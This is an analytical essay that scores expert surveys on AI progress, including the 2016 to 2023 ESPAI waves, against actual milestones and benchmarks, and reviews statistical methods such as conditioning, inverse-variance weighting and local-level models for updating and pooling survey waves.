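In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a quickly written blog post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Levermore (2023) compared the survey's forecasts with what AI had since done. For each task, he took the median number of years respondents had given for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task would be feasible. He then judged from public evidence whether AI could do the task by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because the survey's definition of "feasible" gave a lab a year to do the task, he considered only what respondents had expected to become feasible in the first five and a half years.

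He estimated that the experts had expected AI to master about nine of the 32 tasks in that time. He judged that it had mastered ten, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate a set of probabilities was. Write p for the probability that someone gave an event, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference over all N forecasts:

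B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21.

The Python task shows how a single forecast affects the score. Respondents gave AI a 10% chance of doing the task within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. For the 5.5-year mark, which falls between the two, Levermore rounded the probability down to 10%. AI could in fact write the code, so the task adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the experts' total error. Six tasks of this kind produce about 70% of that total.

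The experts' score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.22 that someone would have scored by giving every task the same 28% chance, knowing only that the experts expected nine successes. The experts were about right on how many tasks AI would master, but they had little idea which ones.

Levermore also recalculated the score as if the experts had put every date later or sooner by the same factor.

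| Change to all the dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both) |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

Every change to the experts' timelines made the score worse, which Levermore takes as slight evidence against timelines much longer or shorter than theirs. The evidence is very slight, because the differences in score are about as large as the effect of one or two doubtful judgments. Changing his judgment on one task with a 10% forecast moves the score by 0.025. On 3 March 2023 he decided that AI could explain its moves in computer games after all, and the score went from 0.19 to 0.21. The copy of his post on the AI Impacts blog still gives 0.19.

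The high-school history essay was also a borderline case. It had to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors", and Levermore judged that AI could not yet do this. One reader asked a history teacher to mark an essay by ChatGPT, and it got 5 out of 9, which is a solid pass but not a high grade. Levermore later commented that GPT-4 probably did meet the standard, but he did not change his table. Counting the essay as done would raise the corrected score to 0.24. He estimated that ten tasks had been done, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. If the true number was 15 and the five extra tasks all had 10% forecasts, the experts would have scored 0.34, which is worse than if they had forecast 50% for every task.

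Rounding down, which Levermore worried was unfair to the experts, makes very little difference. Drawing straight lines between their medians and reading off the probability at 5.5 years gives 0.22. A more serious problem is that a task can be feasible before anyone has done it. Levermore could count only what labs had made public, so his count of ten is probably too low, and the experts may have been more pessimistic about AI than the comparison of nine with ten suggests.

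He also tried one random shuffle of the forecasts among the tasks, which scored 0.31, and concluded that the experts had some sense of which areas would progress fastest. The evidence for this is weak, because under his scoring rule the average shuffle scores about 0.27, and roughly one in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts.

### The 2022 answers to the same questions

The 2016 respondents look worse, or at least luckier, when compared with the 2022 respondents. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander compared the median dates from both waves with what AI had done by 2023. He found that the 2016 dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. For the 2022 wave, he counted nine tasks that AI had mastered before the median date and none that it had mastered after. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of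 happening so soon.

AI had done some of these tasks before the 2022 survey. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough for the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't include things that had already happened. As Alexander points out, that wouldn't explain the forecasts for five more milestones. His judges thought ChatGPT, which came out after the survey closed, had met them, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

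The count of nine to none is still a little unfair, because the earliest median date in the 2022 wave was 2024, so in 2023 AI could not yet have missed any of the median dates. The eight successes on tasks given less than a 10% chance are better evidence, since even a 10% chance for each of the 32 tasks would imply only about three successes. Respondents may also have read the milestones more strictly than the judges did, because beating professionals at one table is not the same as winning a tournament with thousands of entrants. Alexander scores two tasks inconsistently in his tables, counting speech transcription and 3D reconstruction from video as done for the 2016 wave but not for the 2022 wave.

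He also reports that the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. Given this and the weak result of the shuffling test, it is hard to credit the 2016 respondents with much foresight about particular tasks. They mostly forecast five or ten years, which was about right for a while.

### Milestones in December 2026

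Levermore thought he would probably update his verdicts after a year, but nearly four years later his table still stops in February 2023. Since then, AI has outpaced the forecasts most in mathematics.

The 2023 wave included a new task about long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of achieving this by 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI in November 2026, about 24 years before that date.

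Whether this meets the milestone depends on how much people helped. The milestone requires AI to take a list of such problems and "solve one without more input from humans", whereas a proof "with AI" could involve anything from a single request to months of joint work. Other results from the same autumn fit the wording more closely. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace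 problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that a model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. It would now be hard to argue that no leading lab could meet this milestone.

The milestone on publishable theorems requires AI to come up with the theorems and to prove them "routinely and autonomously". OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had given it, so its results show the proving part of the milestone but not the part that involves deciding what is worth proving.

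The question about the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America, has no such clause and only requires AI to do as well as the best human entrants. The median respondent in 2016 expected this to happen in 2051. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026) reported that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. This is indirect evidence, because the Olympiad is for school students, but models that settle open research problems should also manage the Putnam.

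Building a payment site is another task that AI must do "without more input from humans". *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. A website that takes payments is a far smaller job, so the task is almost certainly feasible. Still, Sumner's project doesn't prove that AI could do the job alone, because he supervised it.

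Some forecasts were too early. For eight tasks, the median forecast in 2016 was at least a 50% chance that AI would succeed within five and a half years. Levermore judged that AI had mastered only four of them by February 2023. The other four were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry. Respondents had been especially confident about Angry Birds, giving AI a 90% chance of success within six years. A lab that spent a year on the game might well have succeeded, but doing so would bring little money or prestige.

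The table lists selected milestones. The 2016 and 2022 dates are medians from respondents who gave years. The 2023 dates are the years in which the combined curve reaches 50%, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Milestone, with key wording | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 2026 | 2025 | 2028 or earlier | Met in 2021, according to Alexander |
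| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2051 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | Very probably met, judging by the Olympiad scores that AFP reported |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" fit for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove" | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Proving met, to judge by Mowshowitz's account; choosing the theorems not shown |
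| From a list of long-standing open problems, "solve one without more input from humans" | – | – | 2050 | Very probably met; Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes a case where the model found the argument |
| "Build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing", "without more input from humans" | – | – | 2028 or earlier | Almost certainly feasible, given the much larger project that Sumner describes |
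| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2021–22 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | Not met in February 2023, according to Levermore |
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2020 | 2024 | 2028 or earlier | Not met in February 2023, according to Levermore |
| "Physically install the electrical wiring in a new home, without more input from humans" | – | – | 2040 | Too new for the 2023 scorings; success in mathematics and software is no evidence either way |

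The verdicts on laundry and Angry Birds are too old to describe what robots and game-playing programs can do in December 2026, but they still show that the dates forecast in 2016 were too early, since those dates had passed by the time Levermore checked.

### Forecasts about the next year or two

Surveys with shorter horizons can be checked sooner. In 2022, the same year as the second ESPAI wave, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 88 superforecasters and 74 experts, according to Grace and colleagues. Some of its questions concerned AI's future scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about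 long texts). The 2022 ESPAI respondents had also expected slower progress on language tasks than occurred, and the superforecasters made a similar mistake despite their record in other fields.

Some other evidence suggests that good forecasters find AI hard to predict. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both sets, but by less on the AI questions. The AI questions may just have been harder than the rest, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

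Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey forecast the best benchmark scores that AI would reach by the end of that year, and their forecasts were much more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, analysed the answers of 421 people, whom the AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. They were very different from the ESPAI respondents, as most were early in their careers and half expected HLMI by 2030.

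| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

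Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was far off. Some starting scores went out of date while people were still answering. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The organisers added the new figures several weeks after launching the survey, so early and late respondents were extrapolating from different numbers.

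The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. This was again partly because the survey gave an outdated baseline, $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even if respondents had tripled the correct end-of-2024 total of about $6.4 billion, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

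LEAP, the monthly expert panel, made the forecast that AI has outpaced most quickly so far. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its panellists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

A reader commented under the institute's post that the set contained only 15 hard problems. When the question was asked, the top four models had each solved one, for a combined total of three. GPT-5.2 solved five, adding two to the combined total. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecasts amounted to about two solved problems for 2026 and five for 2030. The experts did underestimate progress, but a few lucky solutions could make a fairly modest improvement look "five years early".

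The forecast for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, was also nearly overtaken. A result METR published in the last days of LEAP's spring 2026 survey already covered more than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year. It also passed the general public's median forecast of 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked when AI would be able to complete eight-hour tasks. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Given METR's result, the public's date in particular looks very late.

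### What an early arrival proves

If experts were well calibrated, AI would reach about half of the milestones before their 50% dates, sometimes long before, and the rest later. Suppose that in 2023 one expert gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026, and another gave it 30%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is six times as likely under the second forecast. Someone who had found the two experts equally credible should now favour the second by six to one, but the proof does not refute the first, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty.

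Many early arrivals are stronger evidence than one to the extent that they are independent. Five independent early arrivals would favour the second expert by 6⁵, or nearly 8,000, to one, but if a single breakthrough lies behind all five, the odds may be little more than six to one. Milestones are seldom independent. ChatGPT alone accounted for five of Alexander's nine early arrivals, and one advance in mathematical reasoning could have brought forward the Putnam, publishable theorems and the Riemann hypothesis together. Late arrivals can share a cause too, since slow progress in robotics would delay both laundry and wiring.

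Working out a new date for HLMI from these misses is harder still. HLMI can't arrive until AI can do the last task. An early success in mathematics brings it forward only if mathematics would otherwise have been among the last tasks, or if whatever made the success possible also speeds up progress on the rest. AI that can do original mathematics can probably help with AI research too, so the second condition may well hold, but the benchmark results don't show how large the speedup would be.

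The AI Digest survey allows a small test of whether forecasters' near-term accuracy is related to their long-term views. According to Epoch AI, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly but not significantly better, so one year of results gave no reason to prefer either group's date. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks, so that error is of very little use in judging which group was closer on extinction.

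The early mathematics results cast doubt on the respondents' view of which tasks AI would master last. In the 2023 wave, the 50% date for solving a Millennium-type problem was 2050, three years after the 2047 date for HLMI. These dates don't contradict each other, because different people answered the two questions and almost no human worker could solve such a problem. But AI has now solved one, while many physical jobs still need people. An expert who expected deep mathematics to be the final obstacle has reason to rethink the 2047 date, which could move earlier or later depending on how hard the physical work turns out to be.

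### The questions that aged fastest

Forecasts about mathematics have missed by the most years. A model can attempt mathematical tasks thousands of times on a computer, and people or proof checkers can verify the answers. Many respondents thought these tasks were decades away because they saw them as the highest form of human thought. Forecasts about simple language tasks went out of date sooner after the survey, in some cases before the 2022 respondents had answered, but they missed by fewer years because the predicted dates were closer.

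Some benchmark forecasts hold up much longer than others. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast lasted weeks, while the AI Digest forecasts mostly held for a year. The AI Digest's respondents expected rapid progress in general, and progress in 2025 happened to be rapid. A benchmark forecast can also become useless without being wrong, once models solve nearly every problem and the score has little room to rise.

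Forecasts about robots and games have more often been too early. The experts' 2016 forecasts for folding laundry and playing Angry Birds are two examples. These errors are easier to overlook because news outlets don't report that a robot still can't fold shirts quickly when the forecast date passes. Anyone who judges the surveys only by headlines about AI will therefore think the experts were always too cautious.

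## Statistical methods for updating an old survey and pooling waves

The 2024 ESPAI results are still unpublished in December 2026, so only three waves are available, and the newest is more than three years old. Statistical methods exist for updating an old survey and for combining several, but the right method depends on what the result is for. A journalist may want to know what AI researchers think now, a historian how their opinions have changed since 2016, and a planner when HLMI is most likely to arrive.

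No single updated forecast date would suit the journalist, the historian and the planner. The journalist should rely mainly on the newest wave and allow for changes of opinion since then. The historian has to keep the waves separate, because averaging them would hide how opinions changed. The planner can treat researchers' opinions as one kind of evidence among several, and may reasonably give more weight to people whose earlier forecasts came true.

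### Updating one old survey

The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, so we can strike out that part of the forecast and rescale the rest:

F(t | not by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Here F(t) is the original probability of arrival by year t, and s is a year that we know has passed without HLMI. The top of the fraction is the probability of arrival between s and t, and the bottom is the probability of getting past s without HLMI. For the 2016 forecast this gives

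(0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.44

The chance of HLMI by 2061 falls from 50% to 44%. The new 50% date is the year in which the original curve reaches 55%, since (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.50. The original curve takes 36 years to climb from 10% to 50%, so at the same pace it would reach 55% four or five years later, in about 2066. If the curve flattens after 2061, as the 2023 curve does after its midpoint, the date would be later.

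The 2023 forecast gives the same two probabilities for earlier dates, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the same calculation will lower the chance of HLMI by 2047 from 50% to 44%.

The formula also changes how much each respondent counts. The aggregate forecast is an average of individual curves, and applying the formula to the average is the same as updating each person's curve and then giving person i a weight proportional to

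1 − F_i(s)

This is the probability that person i gave to HLMI not arriving by year s. It is low for people who expected HLMI early, so their forecasts get less weight.

Take Ana and Ben, the two imaginary respondents from the first section, and suppose that ten years have passed without HLMI. Ana had given that a 50% chance and Ben 99%, so Ana now has about a third of the weight and Ben two-thirds. Their average originally reached 50% in year 22. After updating, Ana gives HLMI an 86% chance by that year and Ben gives it 7%, so the new forecast is

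⅓ × 86% + ⅔ × 7% ≈ 33%

The planner might accept this. If Ana and Ben represent two theories about AI, the theory that made the observed outcome twice as likely deserves twice the weight. But the journalist wants to know what a new survey would find, and there Ana would count as much as Ben. If they had learned nothing in ten years except that HLMI had not arrived, the new average would be about 47%. To estimate current opinion, one should therefore update each person's curve first and then average the curves with equal weight, which requires the individual answers and not just the published curve.

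A more serious fault in both versions is that they always make the forecast later, however fast AI is improving, because conditioning on non-arrival can only lower the probability of arrival by a given year. Applied to the 2016 forecast in October 2023, the formula would have given HLMI a bit less than a 50% chance by 2061. The researchers surveyed that month gave it 50% by 2047. The formula moved the forecast in the wrong direction because non-arrival was the only new information it used from those seven years.

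Non-arrival was not even much of a surprise, since the 2016 forecast had given it a 90% chance up to 2025. Progress on the way to HLMI can be much more informative. Suppose that Ana had also given AI a 30% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem within the ten years, that Ben had given it 5%, and that AI has solved one. Ana's forecast made this six times as likely as Ben's did. Her weight relative to his was 1 to 2 after the non-arrival, and it now becomes 6 to 2, or three-quarters of the total. The chance of HLMI by year 22 rises to

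¾ × 86% + ¼ × 7% ≈ 66%

This is well above the original 50%. The calculation is crude because it assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent for each person, and that Ben doesn't change his HLMI forecast after being so wrong about mathematics. Someone could try a rough version with the real data, because each ESPAI respondent also forecast four narrow tasks. But four tasks are a short track record, and someone would have to decide which of them AI can now do.

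The planner may also want forecasts that don't depend on a survey. Grace and colleagues list several models of when human-level or transformative AI will arrive. Their median dates range from 2052, for a model based on comparisons with biological brains, to later than 3000, for one based on the number of insights still needed. Because these dates differ so much, the combined forecast would depend mostly on how much the planner trusted each model.

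### Averages of several waves

The simplest way to pool the three waves is to average their 50% dates:

(2061 + 2060 + 2047) / 3 = 2056

Averaging the three waves gives 2056, but two of them gave 2060 and 2061, and the other gave 2047. The average also gives an answer from 2016 the same weight as one from 2023, which assumes that both are equally good guides to current opinion.

Averaging the horizons instead gives a worse result. The horizons were 45, 37 and 24 years, which average about 35. Counted from December 2026, this gives a date of about 2062, later than the date from any single wave. Horizons from different years have different starting points, so they have to be converted to calendar dates before averaging.

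Another option is to weight every respondent equally. The waves had 259, 461 and 1,714 HLMI forecasts, so the 2023 wave gets 70% of the weight and the average becomes 2051. This average looks more up to date only because the largest wave is also the newest. If the 2016 and 2023 waves had swapped sizes, the same method would have given 2059. A larger sample measures opinion at the time of the survey more precisely, but it goes out of date as fast as a small one.

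Election analysts often weight each poll by one divided by its squared standard error (the typical size of its random sampling error), which is better founded than weighting by the number of respondents alone. Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005) illustrates this with two imaginary polls taken at about the same time. One finds 53% support for a party among 1,400 people, and the other finds 50% among 2,500. The weighted average is 51.1%, with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 and 2.0 for the separate polls. Jackman warns that this works only if both polls measure the same thing without bias. If they share a bias, pooling increases confidence in an incorrect estimate.

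### Allowing for drift and survey offsets

ESPAI waves come years apart, so they can differ because opinion has moved as well as through sampling error. Surveys with different questions or populations can also differ by a lasting offset. A standard statistical model, called a local-level model, includes all three causes. For wave k, write

y_k = μ_k + d_k + e_k

μ_k = μ_(k−1) + u_k

Here y_k is the published date, and μ_k is the date the whole population of researchers would have given at the time if asked in a standard way. The survey offset is d_k, the sampling error is e_k, and the opinion drift since the previous wave is u_k. The model treats these three terms as random with mean zero, and the analyst must specify a standard deviation for each.

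Suppose an old wave gave 2060 with a standard error of 5 years and a new one gave 2047 with a standard error of 2 years (both standard errors are made up for illustration). To estimate opinion at the time of the new wave, we calculate a variance for each wave by squaring the typical size of each error it could make in measuring that opinion and adding the squares. We then weight each wave in inverse proportion to its variance.

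| Assumption | Variance of old wave | Variance of new wave | Weight on new wave | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift, no offset | 5² = 25 | 2² = 4 | 86% | 2048.8 | 1.9 years |
| Drift with a standard deviation of 10 years | 5² + 10² = 125 | 4 | 97% | 2047.4 | 2.0 years |
| The same drift, plus an unknown offset in the new wave with a standard deviation of 10 years | 125 | 2² + 10² = 104 | 55% | 2052.9 | 7.5 years |

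The first row is based on the assumption that both waves measure the same unchanging opinion. The new wave gets most of the weight because its sampling error is smaller. This row has the smallest standard error, but its assumption is the least believable, since the whole 13-year gap would have to be due to chance.

The second row assumes that opinion may have moved by about ten years since the old wave. Even a perfect measurement of the old opinion would be a poor guide to the new one, so the old wave gets only 3% of the weight. This row best matches the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI waves, which used nearly the same questionnaire. Pooling them would therefore change the estimate of what researchers thought in October 2023 by a few months at most.

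In the third row, the new survey may differ from the old one by an unknown offset because of its wording or sample. The old wave is out of date and the new one may be off by about as much, so each gets roughly half the weight. The model splits the 13-year gap into 5.7 years of drift, 5.7 years of offset and 1.6 years of sampling error. Drift and offset get equal shares only because the analyst assumed they were equally large. A single gap isn't enough to determine how much came from each.

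The result also depends on which survey we take as the standard. The third row estimates the date the old survey would have given if repeated at the time of the new one, which is 2052.9. If we instead take the new survey as the standard and put the unknown offset in the old wave, the estimate is 2047.2. Neither estimate is wrong, but an analyst who publishes a pooled date should say which survey they took as the standard.

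An offset is an even bigger problem for the historian, who wants to know the change itself. Without an offset, the 95% interval for the change in the example runs from 2 to 24 years earlier. With one, it runs from 35 years earlier to 9 years later, so opinion could have moved in either direction.

A 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives early evidence of how large real offsets are. It asked AI and robotics experts a question almost identical to the HLMI one. Grace and colleagues report that the median date was 2061 for his AI experts and 2065 for his roboticists, compared with 2057 for their own machine learning researchers. This suggests that surveying a different population within the field might shift the date by less than ten years. Changing the wording can shift it much further, since the HLMI and FAOL dates in the 2023 wave were 69 years apart. A standard deviation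 of ten years for the offset would therefore be much too small for a survey that asked about occupations instead of tasks.

Pooling is most useful where single waves are noisy, as with the FAOL date of 2164 from the small 2022 sample. The model would also use the 2016 and 2023 answers to estimate what researchers believed in 2022, which would move that date partway towards the earlier dates from those two waves. It could reduce the noise in the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks in the same way.

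### Why election polls are easier to pool

Jackman used a model of this kind to follow the 2004 Australian election campaign day by day. He had 66 polls from five organisations, based on more than 72,000 interviews. The polls spanned a wider range than the results of 22 elections since 1949. Differences between the organisations, which pollsters call "house effects", accounted for 41% of the variation.

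Jackman could separate house effects from real changes in support partly because each organisation had polled many times during the same months, so he could see which ones were consistently high or low compared with the others. He also knew the true level of support at the election, when the governing Coalition won 52.74% of the vote after preferences. By forcing the trend to end at that figure, he estimated that an internet poll had understated the Coalition's support by 5.7 points on average, and a mostly face-to-face poll by 4.9. He writes that without this anchor the model "unravels", because different combinations of support and bias would fit the polls equally well.

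AI surveys lack both the repeated results from each pollster and the election results that analysts can use to compare political polls. Zhang and colleagues ran one survey, the team at University College London ran another, and LEAP has asked its AGI question once. With a single result from each, an analyst can't tell a house effect from a change of opinion. Later events won't settle the matter either. If HLMI arrives in 2040, we will know how good the forecasts were, but not what the average researcher believed in 2023, which only a survey that reached nearly everyone could have shown.

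Pooling more surveys doesn't remove a bias that they all share. Before an election, analysts sometimes assume that house effects cancel out on average, as Jackman did in an earlier version of his paper. The election result showed that the five organisations had instead understated the Coalition's support by an average of 2.8 points. In a later paper on poll averages, Jackman notes that the Australian polls of 2019 were mostly inaccurate, and so were averages of them. AI surveys could easily share a bias too, for example if people with strong views on AI are more likely to reply to all of them.

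Detecting small changes in opinion takes large samples. Jackman calculated that two polls would each need about 65,000 respondents to have a 95% chance of detecting a one-point change in support. In the example with standard errors of 5 and 2 years, two waves would have a 95% chance of detecting a shift only if it were about 19 years or more. A finding of "no significant change" between small waves is therefore weak evidence that opinion stayed the same.

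### What economists do about changing panels

Economists have been surveying professional forecasters for much longer. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) describes the two best-known series. The American Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968 and has had about 40 participants per quarter since the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. The European Central Bank's version began in 1999 and averages a little under 60. Both are panels whose membership changes over time. Participants are anonymous, but each has an identification number, so researchers can follow one person's forecasts from survey to survey.

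Many users look only at the average forecast. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts by a panel of changing composition*, warn that changes in the average combine changes in forecasters' views with changes in who took part. They recommend looking at each forecaster's own series or, if an average is still wanted, calculating it for a fixed group of forecasters.

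In a survey with 40 or 60 participants, one person can visibly change the average. Suppose five forecasters expect inflation of 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.1% and 4.0%, for an average of 2.4%. If the fifth skips the next round and the others repeat their forecasts, the average falls to just under 2.0%, and it looks as if forecasters have come to expect less inflation.

Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, found this problem in the European survey, where more than half of the forecasters do not take part regularly. Their method keeps a running estimate of what an absent forecaster would say, based on how that person's forecasts relate to those of the people who did reply, instead of dropping the forecaster or reusing their last answer. In the example, it would treat the fifth forecaster as probably still well above the rest. In tests on nearly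 25 years of inflation forecasts, the method was more accurate than a simple average of the forecasts received, especially when many people were joining or leaving.

Only part of this would work for ESPAI. In the 2023 wave, one person out of 1,714 could change the average probability by at most 0.06 percentage points, so the larger risk is whole groups joining or leaving. ESPAI also draws a new sample each time, so there are no earlier answers from which to estimate an absent person's answer. The economists learn whose forecasts to trust because they find out the actual inflation rate every few months, whereas an HLMI forecast may take decades to score.

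AI surveys could also follow the economic surveys in asking about fixed events as well as fixed horizons. In the American survey, forecasters gave probabilities for inflation in 2016 eight times, from early 2015 to late 2016, so any change in a forecaster's answers was a change of mind about the same event. ESPAI's fixed-years questions count from the date of each survey, so "within 20 years" meant by 2042 in the 2022 wave and by 2043 in the 2023 wave. Adamczewski points out that anyone comparing the waves therefore has to fit full curves to the answers first. If every wave also asked for the probability of HLMI by the end of 2050, readers could compare the raw answers directly.

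### Making waves comparable

No model can remove an unknown offset from two survey results, so it is better to measure or avoid it. The easiest step is to run one analysis on the raw answers from every wave. Adamczewski's code is public and makes it easy to switch between methods. The analysis should include data cleaning, because the same cleaning rules can affect each wave differently. By their own counts, Grace and colleagues excluded nearly 8% of the timing answers in 2023, mostly because they were incomplete or had probabilities that fell over time, but about 4% in 2022. For 2016, they give only the number of responses before cleaning.

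The next step is to reweight the waves to have the same mix of people and question versions. Each group's weight is its share in the target mix divided by its share in the sample. Among respondents whose region is known, about 33% in 2016 and 39% in 2023 had studied in Asia. To give the 2016 wave the 2023 mix, an analyst would weight each Asian-educated respondent by 39/33 ≈ 1.18 and everyone else by 61/67 ≈ 0.91. Uneven weights make a result less precise, but here the effect is the same as losing about four of 259 respondents.

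Waves also need reweighting by question framing. The 2023 wave was split almost evenly between the two framings, but a wave with a 60/40 split could show forecasts moving by a year or two even if opinions hadn't changed. Reweighting can correct this almost perfectly because the organisers assigned the framings at random. It works less well for venues and regions, since the few people who reply from a small group may not be typical of it.

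If the organisers want to change a question, they should ask the old and new versions side by side. National statistical offices do this when they redesign a survey, and call it a parallel run. Statistics Netherlands' *Transition plan redesign of the Dutch Labour Force Survey* describes it as collecting data under both designs at once, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the redesign for a real change in employment. According to Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection*, the recommended order is to start with a small experiment inside the existing survey, extend the new method if there is no sign of a major break, and finally keep the old method for only a small part of the sample.

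In the example with the 2060 and 2047 waves, suppose that a random half of the new wave had answered the old wording. The smaller sample would raise the standard error for that half from 2 years to about 2.8, but its answers would have no unknown offset. Combined with the old wave, they would give an estimate with a standard error of less than 3 years, compared with 7.5 in the table. The difference between the two halves would also measure the offset, so later waves could use the new wording alone.

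Without a parallel run, statisticians can try to estimate the break from the series itself. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities due to a survey redesign* (2010) does this for a Dutch survey on social participation and environmental consciousness. Its model is similar to Jackman's but adds a step change when the new design begins. It assumes that the underlying trend would otherwise have continued smoothly. A sudden, lasting jump at the redesign stands out in a long, regular series, but three ESPAI waves are too few to distinguish such a jump from ordinary change.

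To help with respondent turnover, the organisers could use an overlapping panel, inviting some people from the previous wave again alongside the fresh sample. Changes in the returning group's answers would measure drift, and comparing the two groups would show how much newcomers' views differ.

Even a modest response would be useful. In 2019, 49 of the roughly 259 people who had forecast HLMI in 2016 gave a usable second answer. At the same rate, the 1,714 people from 2023 would provide more than 300 pairs. If people's first and second answers were correlated at 0.8, those pairs would measure a change in opinion about as precisely as two fresh samples of 1,600 people each. The organisers would need to be able to match each person's answers over many years. The Philadelphia Fed warns that some early identification numbers in its survey may have belonged to more than one forecaster, and that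 it is hard to decide what to do with a number when a forecaster changes employer.

### How far three waves can take us

The local-level model requires an estimate of the typical size of opinion drift, and the published ESPAI waves provide only two changes to base it on. The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years to 2022, and then by 13 years in fourteen months. Together, these changes give an estimated standard deviation of about 8 years for the drift in a single year. Even if the waves had no sampling error, the 95% interval would run from about 4 to more than 50 years. A fourth wave would narrow the interval, but its upper end would still be nearly four times the estimate.

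The model also assumes that opinion drifts in small random steps at a steady rate. The waves look more like a long quiet period followed by a sudden change. If opinion moves this way, a single average rate will overstate the uncertainty in quiet years and understate it after a breakthrough.

In this model, the best guess for today is still 2047, but the uncertainty grows with time. A standard deviation of 8 years after one year becomes about 14 after three, rather than 24, because random movements partly cancel out. Two standard deviations around 2047 then cover 2019 to 2075. Researchers in 2026 can't forecast that HLMI will arrive in 2019, so the model is clearly too simple. An analyst could avoid such results by modelling the logarithm of the horizon, which keeps the date in the future.

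One could instead assume that the recent trend has continued. The table shows what different assumptions about the period since October 2023 imply for a survey in December 2026.

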